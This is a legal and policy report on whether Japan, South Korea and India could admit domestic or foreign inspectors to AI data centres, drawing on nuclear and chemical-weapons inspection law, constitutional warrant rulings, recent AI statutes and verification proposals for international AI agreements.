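India's conduct at the OPCW fits this explanation fairly well. It insists that only a consensus of members may change how inspections are distributed, and that the system should not be "in any way diluted". It also objects when equal rules might have unequal effects. In one statement, India argued that selecting plants in a way that favoured large automated factories over small multipurpose ones would hold back emerging economies. India (2025) added that inspections must not impede economic and technological advancement. Some of this is ordinary self-interest. India is already near its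 ceiling, so more inspections worldwide would fall mostly on other countries.

Equal inspection cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would subject all its members to the same on-site inspections, but India refused to sign it, objecting that it left existing nuclear arsenals in place. India seems to require that everyone give up the weapon, with equal inspection as a consequence.

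India also had much less to lose from chemical inspections than from nuclear ones. Mustard gas added little to its security, and once the gas was destroyed, there was no chemical arsenal for inspectors to find. India limits nuclear inspections to protect weapons that it still has and considers essential. It might well have refused a treaty abolishing mustard gas on unequal terms, but it would have done so on principle, not because its survival was at stake.

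Trade pushed India in the same direction. The Convention bans its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders, a serious threat to a country with a large chemical industry, and India's own Act now makes such sales punishable by prison. Trade pressure worked on the nuclear side too, but the two cases differ in what India could negotiate. With the IAEA, it could choose an agreement limited to listed facilities. The Convention has no such option, and Article XXII forbids reservations to its articles. India had to accept all of it or stay outside, so it joined and wrote its reservations into sections 4 and 19(7) of its Act.

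## Who may enter an AI data centre today

An AI data centre normally holds neither uranium nor toxic chemicals, so the nuclear and chemical laws of Japan, South Korea and India give inspectors almost no legal basis for entering one. Officials who want to learn how a company trained a model need the owner's consent or another statute that allows entry. That statute must comply with the country's constitution. The constitutions of Japan and South Korea require a judge's warrant for searches, though courts in both countries exempt many regulatory inspections. India's constitution does not require a warrant.

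### Warrants in Japan

Article 35 of Japan's constitution protects homes, papers and belongings against entry, search and seizure unless a judge has issued a warrant describing the place and the things sought. The wording suits a police search, but most official visits to businesses are not police searches. Tax officials check books and health officials check kitchens, usually without suspecting anyone of a crime.

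In November 1972 the Supreme Court decided how far Article 35 applies to such visits. A trader in Kawasaki, an industrial city next to Tokyo, had refused to let tax officials inspect his records, and prosecutors charged him with refusing an inspection. He argued that the officials should have had a warrant. The Court accepted that Article 35 can apply outside criminal investigations, but it upheld his conviction for four reasons:

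- the officials wanted to assess tax, not to prosecute him;
- inspections of this kind did not generally serve to collect evidence of crime;
- the law put pressure on him through a penalty, but did not let officials force their way in;
- fair taxation was an important public aim, and the power was not out of proportion to it.

The Court reasoned similarly in 1992, and again required no warrant, when it considered a law that let officials enter buildings around Narita airport that militant opponents of the airport had used as bases. It considered whether entry was essential to the law's public purpose, whether entry would lead directly to a prosecution, and how directly the officials used force.

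A law that let officials enter a data centre to check training records, with a fine for refusal, would probably pass these tests, but a power to force entry would be much harder to defend. Japanese law lets tax evasion investigators and officials who fear for a child's safety force entry, but both need a judge's permission first.

Officials may be able to inspect a data centre's computers without entering the building. In 2017 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because Article 35 of the constitution also protects private domains comparable to a home. A company could cite that ruling to challenge a law that let officials connect to its servers from outside, but its case would be weaker than the suspect's, because the police had tracked him in secret to build a prosecution.

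### Warrants in South Korea

Article 12 of South Korea's constitution allows searches and seizures only as a statute provides, and requires a warrant issued by a judge at a prosecutor's request. Article 16 applies the same warrant rule to searches of a residence, a term Korean scholars generally take to include workplaces. Neither article mentions administrative inspections, so the courts have had to decide when they need a warrant.

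Whether officials need a warrant depends largely on their purpose. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered a case in which customs officers had opened an international parcel, tested a sample and found drugs. It treated this as an ordinary customs check and required no warrant. In 2017 it ruled that a warrant was needed in a case where customs officers had set aside and opened a parcel that prosecutors already suspected. The officers had done this to help the investigation, which made it a criminal search.

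Whether a warrant is needed also depends on the degree of force. In 2004 the Constitutional Court, which reviews statutes, upheld a law that punished suspects for refusing to give fingerprints. It held that no warrant was necessary because the law applied psychological pressure and did not let the police take prints by force. This is close to the Japanese reasoning in the Kawasaki case. The court had gone further in 2002, when it allowed officials to seize and destroy illegal video games without a warrant because urgent action cannot wait for a judge.

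South Korea also has a general statute, the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations. Under Article 5, an agency may investigate only if a law provides for it or the person cooperates voluntarily. The agency must normally give seven days' written notice, but may hand over the notice on arrival if a warning would let the company destroy evidence. A company could easily delete a training log within seven days, so in a serious case the ministry would probably rely on that exception.

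### Privacy and search in India

India's Supreme Court first considered searches in *M.P. Sharma* (1954). A magistrate had issued warrants to search companies in the Dalmia industrial group, and the companies argued that taking their documents forced them to testify against themselves. Eight judges rejected the argument. They also declined to infer a right like the one in the US Fourth Amendment, because the drafters of India's constitution had not included one. In 1974 the Court upheld income-tax searches authorised by senior tax officials rather than judges.

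*Canara Bank*, reported in 2005, limited the inspection powers that a statute may grant. Andhra Pradesh had amended its stamp-duty law so that a district official could authorise "any person" to enter premises, inspect documents for unpaid duty and take them away. The Court struck down the amendment because it required neither grounds for suspicion nor written reasons, and did not limit who could receive the power. The Court also held that customers' papers remain private when a bank keeps them. An Indian data centre could make the same argument about its customers' models and data.

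In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges recognised privacy as a fundamental right and overruled *M.P. Sharma* on that point. The state may now interfere with privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. There is still no general requirement for a warrant. It is also unclear how much of the right companies hold, since the judges were mainly concerned with individuals. But a company can challenge an arbitrary power under the constitution's guarantee of equality, and *Canara Bank* shows that it can defend the privacy of its customers' records.

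An Indian statute could therefore let officials inspect data centres without a warrant, as long as it specified who may enter and on what grounds. The government's lawyers would be wise to also require officials to record their reasons.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan enacted its first general AI statute in June 2025. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) has 28 articles, none of which lets officials enter premises or sets a penalty.

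Article 16 is the provision closest to an investigative power. It directs the government to collect information on AI, to analyse cases in which misuse or inappropriate methods infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on the results. The article covers research and development, so a ministry could study how a company trained a harmful model, but it does not oblige the company to answer the ministry's questions.

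Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act does not specify what cooperation involves and attaches no consequence to a refusal. Article 25 allows the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of ministers under the prime minister, to ask public bodies for documents and explanations. It may also ask anyone else for cooperation if it finds this "particularly necessary". A company may decline, because the article creates no duty to comply.

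A company that refuses mainly risks bad publicity. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may disclose information about a business that violates its obligations, including its name where necessary. Article 16 does not mention naming but allows "other necessary measures". The government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, lists "announcement to business operators and citizens" alongside guidance and advice.

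Japanese law limits even the government's power to name a company that refuses a visit. The Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with official guidance voluntary and forbids officials to treat anyone worse for not following it. If the government named a company purely to punish it for refusing a visit, the company could argue that this broke the Act. The government would have a better defence if it published the name to warn users about a dangerous product.

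So far the government has relied on requests. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright in Japanese animation with its video generator, Sora 2. In January 2026 it asked the company X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. Officials could base both requests on what users had posted online, so they had little need to see a data centre.

Other Japanese laws do give officials a right of entry, but for narrower purposes. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, may enter a company's offices to inspect its handling of personal data, and a company that refuses can be fined. If a developer trained a model on medical records, the commission could examine where the records came from and what the developer did with them. In its best-known action on AI training, in June 2023, the commission only warned OpenAI not to collect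 sensitive personal information for machine learning without people's consent.

Japan's law on subsidies also lets ministries enter recipients' premises to check how they spent the money, and the state has subsidised a good deal of AI computing. In 2024 the industry ministry approved up to 50.1 billion yen for one company, Sakura Internet. An official could presumably check that the company had bought the chips and used them for the approved purpose, but examining a customer's model would be harder to justify as a check on spending.

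Japanese officials therefore cannot enter a data centre just to check how a company trained a model. They need another legal ground, such as an inquiry into personal data or a subsidy, and may inspect only what is relevant to it. However, the AI Promotion Act requires its own review in light of international trends, and a power of entry backed by a modest fine would be consistent with the Kawasaki ruling.

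### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 40 gives the Ministry of Science and ICT a power of entry. The article is titled "Fact-finding investigations" in the version that includes the amendments of 20 January 2026 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Some of those amendments took effect only on 21 July. They concern matters such as the use of AI in the public sector (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026).

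The National Assembly gave Article 40 little thought. According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, the ministry added it to the bill on the same day in November 2024 that a subcommittee approved the text. It told lawmakers it needed the power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes. One lawmaker's aide complained that the state could now investigate companies "whenever it wants".

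Article 40 applies only to certain duties. The ministry may investigate if it finds or suspects a breach of one of these duties, or receives a report or complaint about a breach. It may then demand documents and send officials to visit the company and examine its records. Some of these duties have more to do with training than others.

| Duty | Who must comply | What an investigation could reveal about training |
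|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated material (Article 31(2) and (3)) | Providers of generative AI | Very little, since the question is how the output looks |
| Manage risks and report the results (Article 32(1) and (2)) | Operators of systems above a computing threshold | The amount of computation and the risk work done during training |
| Manage high-impact AI (Article 34(1)) | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as medical devices or hiring | An overview of the training data and the documents the company must keep |

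Article 32 is the most relevant to large models. Its threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, would take about 289 days to reach it. Under the Act's enforcement decree, Article 32 covers a system only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious harm to life, safety or fundamental rights.

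*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reported early in the year that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that probably only a few American ones had. It cites an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4. The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market, but Korean officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas. In South Korea they might find such a model answering users' questions, long after its developer had trained it elsewhere. For information about the training, they would have to rely on the results the developer must submit under Article 32. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, whose duties include submitting these results.

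The high-impact category is also narrow. The ministry's guideline excludes most systems in which a person makes the final decision, and Park reports the ministry's view that few uses other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify. The Act also exempts AI that serves only national defence or security, so Article 40 would not apply to a purely military model.

It is not entirely clear which buildings officials may enter. Most accounts of Article 40 mention the offices of an "AI business operator", a company that develops AI or offers products using it. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and others, told the ministry that a complaint alone could open data centres and laboratories, and all the information in them, to investigation. This is probably right if the AI company runs the data centre itself. If it rents space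 from a property company that neither develops nor offers AI, the landlord is arguably not an AI business operator, and officials might have no right to enter the building. They could still demand the records from the tenant.

### Refusal and the grace period

The Business Software Alliance also wanted officials to obtain a court's permission before any visit, and to investigate only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a violation had occurred. The draft decree let the ministry drop a complaint made for private gain or to obstruct officials, but the alliance found the criteria unclear. Its worry about weak complaints is reasonable, since a rival could file one for free. Its demand for a warrant has less support in South Korean case law, because Article 40 serves a regulatory purpose and does not authorise force. The alliance's argument would be much stronger if the ministry were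 gathering evidence for a prosecution.

The Act sets no direct penalty for turning officials away. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), and Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. The Act's criminal provision, Article 42, deals with leaks of confidential information.

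The ministry would therefore have to prove a violation by other means, order the company to correct it and fine the company if it disobeyed. The ministry would struggle to catch a company that had not shared its training records. By comparison, someone who turns away IAEA inspectors in South Korea can go to prison for up to a year.

Even this limited power is largely on hold. When the Act took effect, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm, says the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, after deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, likewise says investigations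 are generally deferred.

The grace period cannot end before January 2027. No investigation under Article 40 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Act may change before the ministry makes much use of it. A presidential council has called for amendments, mainly because the Act does not clearly divide duties between companies that build AI and companies that use it. The National Assembly has also been considering a separate bill to promote AI data centres, which reached a subcommittee on 24 February 2026 (Gyeonggi Provincial Council, 2026).

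### Korean powers already in use

Older digital laws have brought Korean officials closer to AI training than the AI Basic Act has. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, can demand documents and inspect business premises. In 2021 it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won on the start-up Scatter Lab, largely for training its chatbot, Iruda, on private messages that people had submitted to another of its services. To decide this, the commission had to establish where the training data came from and what the company had told users.

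The commission has since extended this work. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* reports that the commission's plans for 2025 included preliminary on-site inspections of AI services such as agents. In February 2025 the commission announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law, which gave it leverage over a foreign developer without visiting the developer's servers.

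The law on information networks contains the power best suited to inspecting data centres. After a serious security breach, the science ministry may form a joint team of officials and outside experts, demand records from internet companies and data-centre operators, and send the team into their premises to find the cause. The ministry used such a team in 2025, after hackers stole customer data from SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator. The team checked more than 42,000 servers and found malicious software on 28 of them.

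This shows that the ministry can organise a large technical inspection and that a company can keep operating during it. But the investigators were looking for known kinds of malicious software. If hackers stole a model from a Korean data centre, a team could enter to find out how, though it would have no mandate to check whether the developer had trained the model safely.

South Korean officials can enter an AI company's premises to check how it trained a model if they suspect a breach of the duties on large or high-impact systems. Of the three states, only South Korea has an AI statute that allows this. In practice, a company can refuse entry without an immediate fine, and the privacy regulator is still more likely to visit than officials enforcing the AI statute.

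### India's digital laws

India has no dedicated AI law. The electronics ministry concluded in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which Park quotes, that the risks seen so far did not call for one. The guidelines rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and do not themselves create a power of entry.

The main existing law in India is the Information Technology Act, 2000. Two of its sections deal with access and search, but neither gives officials a general right to enter a data centre. Section 29 gives access to computers on reasonable suspicion of a breach, but since a 2008 amendment it has covered only breaches of the rules on digital signatures. Section 80 lets senior police and other authorised officers search without a warrant for people they suspect of offences under the Act, but only in a "public place", such as a hotel or shop, and not in a fenced, guarded data centre.

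India has much stronger powers to demand information. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national agency for cyber security incidents. Section 70B(6), which explicitly covers "data centres", lets it require information from companies and give them directions. Under a 2023 amendment, failing to comply can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both. The Jan Vishwas Act of 2026, which revised penalties in many statutes, may have changed these penalties again.

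CERT-In used the power in April 2022 to issue standing directions. Companies must report serious incidents within six hours, keep system logs for 180 days and hand them over when CERT-In asks. These incidents include attacks on systems related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. If someone broke into an Indian laboratory and altered a model during training, CERT-In could demand the logs and reconstruct much of what had happened. But its demands must relate to cyber security, so it could hardly ask for a training log just to learn how large a model was.

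Section 69 is broader. The central government or a state government may order access to information stored in any computer, for reasons that include national defence, state security, public order and the investigation of crimes. Whoever runs the computer must provide technical help, including decryption, or face up to seven years in prison. The government could probably use this power to order a company to produce training records if it believed that a model threatened national security. Routine safety checks would not fit the listed reasons.

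Indian police can search a data centre under the general criminal procedure code when investigating an offence, usually with a warrant but without one in urgent cases. Training a large model is not an offence in India, so a search would need some other suspected crime, such as data theft.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 adds a regulator that may inspect data and documents, but these powers are of little use for examining equipment. The regulator's officers may not block access to premises or remove equipment if that might disrupt a company's daily work. The government began bringing the Act into force in stages in November 2025, and the provisions on inquiries are due to take effect 18 months later, in May 2027.

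In practice, the Indian government sends letters, much as Japan's does. When users produced obscene images with Grok, the electronics ministry wrote to X on 2 January 2026 and demanded a report within 72 hours on its response. The ministry warned that X could lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, a more serious threat than an inspection for a platform with millions of Indian users.

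Indian officials have no general right to enter a data centre to check how a company trained a model. They can, however, compel a company to produce a great deal of information if they can point to a cyber attack, a crime or a threat to the state.

### Whether a foreigner could come too

None of these AI and digital laws expressly admits a foreign inspector. The international cooperation article in Japan's AI Promotion Act directs the government to help write international norms but does not mention inspection. South Korea's Article 40 gives its power of entry to ministry officials. In India, CERT-In and section 69 work through orders to companies, so neither gives anyone a right of entry that a foreign inspector could share.

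A government might try to get round this by appointing a foreign expert under its own law. This would probably fail in Japan, where the government has held since 1953 that only Japanese nationals may occupy posts that exercise public authority. It has a slightly better chance in South Korea, where the joint teams that investigate security breaches may include outside specialists, and the membership rules refer to expertise rather than nationality. A foreign engineer could perhaps join one of these teams, but would work for the Korean ministry and could look only for the cause of the breach.

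In India, *Canara Bank* makes such appointments risky. The Court objected to a stamp-duty law that let an official, without guidance, hand the power of entry to "any person". The nuclear statute of 2025 also lets the government authorise "any person" to inspect plants. It gives more guidance, since it limits the places and purposes of inspection, but an owner could still cite the case against a foreign inspector whom Parliament had never mentioned.

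No court in the three countries appears to have ruled on a foreign inspector's right to enter private premises, even though the IAEA and the OPCW have visited hundreds of sites there. The rulings on domestic inspections are therefore the only guide. Their outcomes depend on the inspection's purpose, the force used and whether the inspection was proportionate, and nothing in them suggests that an inspection would be unlawful merely because the inspector is foreign. A company in Japan or South Korea might have a better argument against an inspection if the findings could reach local prosecutors, because the inspection would then start to resemble a search for evidence.

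For now, a foreign inspector can enter only by invitation. Several companies may have to agree, since one may own the building, another the chips and a third the model. The building's owner can show a visitor the cooling system and the locked cabinets, but it usually has no right to open a customer's cabinet, and the training records belong to the customer.

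## Admitting foreign inspectors to AI facilities

No treaty yet sends inspectors into data centres, so proposals are the only guide to what a law would have to allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes technical and human ways of checking how a state uses thousands of AI chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines which AI agreements governments could check now and which would need years of preparation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

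MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties on large systems. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

These proposals contain little about the law of the countries where the inspectors would work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. They leave legal obstacles aside but warn that these may constrain the proposals before technical obstacles do.

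### What inspectors would do inside

The simplest task for inspectors is to count the chips and compare them with a register. Under MIRI's draft, each state would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected.

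Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one, using the sampling formula for nuclear fuel assemblies. If someone has removed or swapped 500 chips in a hall of 50,000, inspectors who check 230 at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 16 have been removed or swapped, inspectors have to check about 6,700 for the same chance.

Some of this could be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them. This requires no visit but gives information only about the chip's location.

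Finding out what the chips compute is much harder. The operator would first declare its work, including the models, data and code. Inspectors could then repeat random segments of a training run on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match. They could also use power meters to estimate the total computing the chips did, then subtract what the operator declared to look for undeclared work. The IAEA draws up a similar balance for plutonium, and measurement error is a problem for both.

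Suppose 50,000 chips run for 30 days and the estimate of their work has a 5 per cent margin of error, equal to the work of 2,500 chips over the same period. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, the margin is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the size of a run that MIRI's draft bans. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of the work going undeclared.

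Devices on the network could narrow the gap by recording samples of the data that passes between chips. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and none is much use if the traffic is encrypted and nobody shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic where the cluster connects to the outside world. The recordings are raw evidence of what the chips did, and someone still has to check them against the rules.

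Security features inside the chips could one day replace many inspectors' visits, but their record so far is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own relevant technologies and those of its competitor AMD.

Interviews need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so many people would have to keep quiet about a secret project of that size. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about interviews when the stakes are high, because a state can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep witnesses away from inspectors. Fewer people may also know about such a project as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

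| Task | Does it need entry? | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Yes, for a reliable check | Secure identification from a distance |
| Read logs | No, if the operator sends them | Whether the logs are complete |
| Check declared workloads | Not always, but inspectors need the models, data and code | Detecting faked results |
| Attach monitoring devices | Yes, to install and examine them | Devices that both sides can trust |
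| Interview staff | No, though private meetings help | Whether people will talk |
| Look for undeclared sites | Yes, once there is a suspect building | Finding small or hidden sites |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Physical inspection is available now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. A law passed soon would therefore mostly authorise people to count and visually inspect hardware. It should also allow for verification devices that are still in development.

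### Whether training leaves traces

Two particles of dust revealed a plutonium experiment in Seoul 15 years after it took place. Inspectors could not rely on similar traces in a data centre. The same chips can train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the weather, and no known test of a chip shows afterwards which of these it did.

Training leaves files, messages and electricity bills, and people remember it. The company can delete its files in minutes. The electricity supplier's records are harder to tamper with, but they show how much power the building used, not what the chips computed. The best evidence is the trained model, if the company releases it or an inspector finds a copy.

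Someone therefore has to create lasting evidence while the training is under way. One method is a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but any change to the file would produce a different string. If a company gives inspectors a commitment for each stage of training, the inspectors can later ask to see a few stages and check that nobody has altered them. Like an IAEA seal, a commitment protects only what it is applied to. A company could secretly run a second job without making commitments for it, so inspectors would still need the power or network readings.

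One lesson of South Korea's 2004 case is that inspectors need a right of entry, because a state can refuse voluntary visits. That lesson is weaker for AI facilities. At South Korea's laser centre, a right of entry was still valuable years after the experiments, because uranium dust could have survived. An AI inspector who arrives a year late may find empty drives. A right of entry therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records, and that duty has to start before the right of entry does.

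A data centre with 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, less than the 24 hours that MIRI's draft gives a state to open a suspected site. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, but someone could still send a model out over the network.

South Korea's claim in the 2004 case that it did not know about its own laboratory's experiments is unconfirmed but plausible. Ministries know even less about the work of private AI companies, so a government could unknowingly sign a false declaration. The law should let the government demand information from anyone who may have it, as Japan's nuclear regulator can when the IAEA raises a question.

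### A data centre with 50,000 chips

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in a country that has joined a treaty like the one MIRI proposed. The data centre has 50,000 chips like the H100 and draws about 50 megawatts. The company rents 30,000 chips to an AI developer and most of the rest to a bank and a hospital group. The host country's defence ministry rents 2,000 in a locked room.

The law first has to define which sites it covers. It could identify them by the number of chips, the amount of computing in a training run, or an activity such as developing advanced AI. With the last two, officials would have to know what the company did before they knew whether they could enter to find out. Anyone can count chips, and the owner knows how many it bought. The law should therefore use a chip threshold to determine which buildings inspectors may enter, and a computing threshold to determine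 what they check there.

Proposals differ widely on how much computing power a facility may have. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, prohibits facilities above 10¹⁹ operations a second, while Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets that limit at 10²⁰, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. This data centre can do about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the first plan would ban it and the second would license it.

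Any threshold will also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Parliaments could therefore leave the threshold to a ministerial order, as Japan and South Korea do with their lists of internationally controlled material. An owner might split chips between buildings to stay under the threshold, so MIRI's draft also counts chips as one cluster if fast enough connections link them.

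Existing laws offer a model for most of the inspectors' tasks, but none fits completely.

| Task | Nearest legal model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Japan's accounting rules for nuclear material | None of the three states keeps such accounts for chips |
| Read logs | India's order to keep system logs for 180 days | It serves cyber security, and only an Indian agency can ask for the logs |
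| Check declared workloads | The power to take samples in Japan's nuclear law | A copied model is the entire product |
| Attach monitoring devices | Japan's power to let the IAEA seal objects at any place the Protocol covers | South Korea's nuclear law sets no penalty for breaking an IAEA seal, and India's new one does not mention them |
| Interview staff | The right to interview in India's chemical weapons law | A customer's engineers may work abroad |
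| Look for undeclared sites | "Any other place" in Japan's nuclear law | South Korea's nuclear law covers only people connected with controlled material |

Local inspection law still applies to the American owner, but its nationality creates two problems. Its records may be stored on its parent company's servers abroad, and American export rules can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with foreigners, who might include Chinese inspectors. The host country cannot waive American export rules, so the treaty would have to require the American government to give permission.

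**Japan.** The Diet could copy most of Article 68 of the nuclear law and admit inspectors "within the scope" of the new treaty. The rule requiring officials to escort inspectors would need more thought. It is manageable for 25 complementary access visits a year, but MIRI's draft provides for continuous on-site verification. If inspectors stayed day and night, each escort post would need more than four full-time officials. Japan could give routine escort work to a body like the Nuclear Material Control Center and reserve its officials for disputes.

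Japan's fine for refusing IAEA inspectors, at most 1 million yen, would also be far too small. A single H100 costs about 30,000 dollars, so the chips in this data centre are worth about 1.5 billion dollars. For nuclear companies, losing their permission to operate is a greater threat than the fine, but AI companies in Japan don't need such permission. MIRI's rule that operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify would be a stronger sanction. Japan would need a statute giving a minister the power to order this.

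**South Korea.** Korean nuclear law admits inspectors to the premises of people who "handle" controlled material. Applying that word to AI facilities would cause arguments, since one company owns the chips and others run programs on them remotely. The AI Basic Act is no clearer, because a chip owner that neither develops nor offers AI may fall outside it. The National Assembly would do better to explicitly cover everyone who owns, operates or rents chips above the threshold. It would also need to set a direct penalty for refusing inspectors, such as the prison term in the nuclear law, because the AI Basic Act has none.

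Under MIRI's draft, South Korea would have to open factories as well as data centres, because monitoring extends to plants that make high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Two of the three companies that make this memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean. Their production methods may be more closely guarded than anything an inspector could see in a data centre.

**India.** The government can admit inspectors to state-owned reactors because it owns them, but this building is private. The best model is India's chemical weapons law, which lists the inspectors' rights and gives the treaty the force of law. Even its ban on sending samples abroad would partly fit, since MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Under the *Canara Bank* ruling, Parliament would need to specify who may enter and on what grounds. The bank and the hospital group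 could challenge a vague law even if the owner did not.

### Customers and the locked room

In all three states, the owner could admit inspectors to the hall and still be unable to show them much, because the training records belong to the AI developer and the data of other customers, such as hospitals, may be encrypted. The statute would have to place duties on customers as well as on the owner. It should also protect an owner who admits inspectors from being sued by a customer for breach of confidence.

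If inspectors find a banned run, either the facility's owner or its customer may be to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations. An owner that promptly reports its customer has a good defence, while staying silent suggests involvement. This only works if the owner can see enough to notice a violation, and an owner that promises customers privacy may see little beyond how many chips they use and for how long.

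That may be enough for the bank and the hospital. An inspector can learn without seeing patient records that a customer never used enough chips for long enough to train a large model. The developer with 30,000 chips is different, because the chips it rents would be enough on their own for a banned run within a day.

The defence ministry's room is harder to open to foreign inspectors. A government might want to exempt it, as South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts purely military AI. That would allow a run the treaty bans, because 2,000 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. MIRI's draft would instead apply more automated checks to sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

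Managed access, as used in chemical inspections, is only partly useful in AI facilities. A state can log off its computers while inspectors look for nerve agent, but inspectors in a data centre need to check what the computers are doing. It would be easier to keep military chips out of commercial data centres, and Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment. They also suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could monitor without knowing where the army had moved them.

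### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the IAEA's methods could offer AI. The comparison works best for chips, which are physical objects that are very difficult to make and come from a few companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium, because a correct count has no measurement error.

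The IAEA can account for nuclear material throughout its life, but this method works badly for AI models because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied easily by anyone who has them. If inspectors found a banned model and watched the company delete it, they could not be sure that no copy survived. They would have to catch the training while it was happening.

The IAEA also benefits from a fairly clear difference between normal and suspicious activity. A power reactor, for example, does not need uranium enriched to 77 per cent. The difference is less clear in AI, because permitted and banned models are trained on the same chips with much the same code, and their training may differ only in scale.

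Harack and colleagues reply that AI inspectors would have tools that nuclear inspectors lacked for most of their history. A company can use cryptography to prove that a record is unchanged while keeping its contents secret. This is a real advantage, but mainly for checking work the company has declared.

Domestic inspections may be a better precedent for continuous inspection. MIRI points out that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. Private businesses can evidently function under constant observation. But those inspectors work for the business's own government, and a company would have more reason to worry about inspectors from a rival state.

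### Whether inspection could leak a model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even a very large model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for the training. Companies and governments therefore fear that visitors would use inspections to steal weights.

This is a weak objection to counting chips. An inspector walking through a data centre sees the building, machines and cables that the inspection is meant to cover. Harack and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at far more sensitive missile sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Searching visitors for storage devices would deal with most of the remaining risk.

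This objection is much stronger against repeating workloads or attaching devices, because these need access to the model or its data traffic. A hidden function in a monitoring device could send out secrets or sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the devices and secure a small computing cluster together. The inspectors would supply and guard the cluster's chips, and the host state would control everything that leaves it, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". The closest existing arrangement to this in the three states is the laboratory that Japan and the IAEA run together at Rokkasho.

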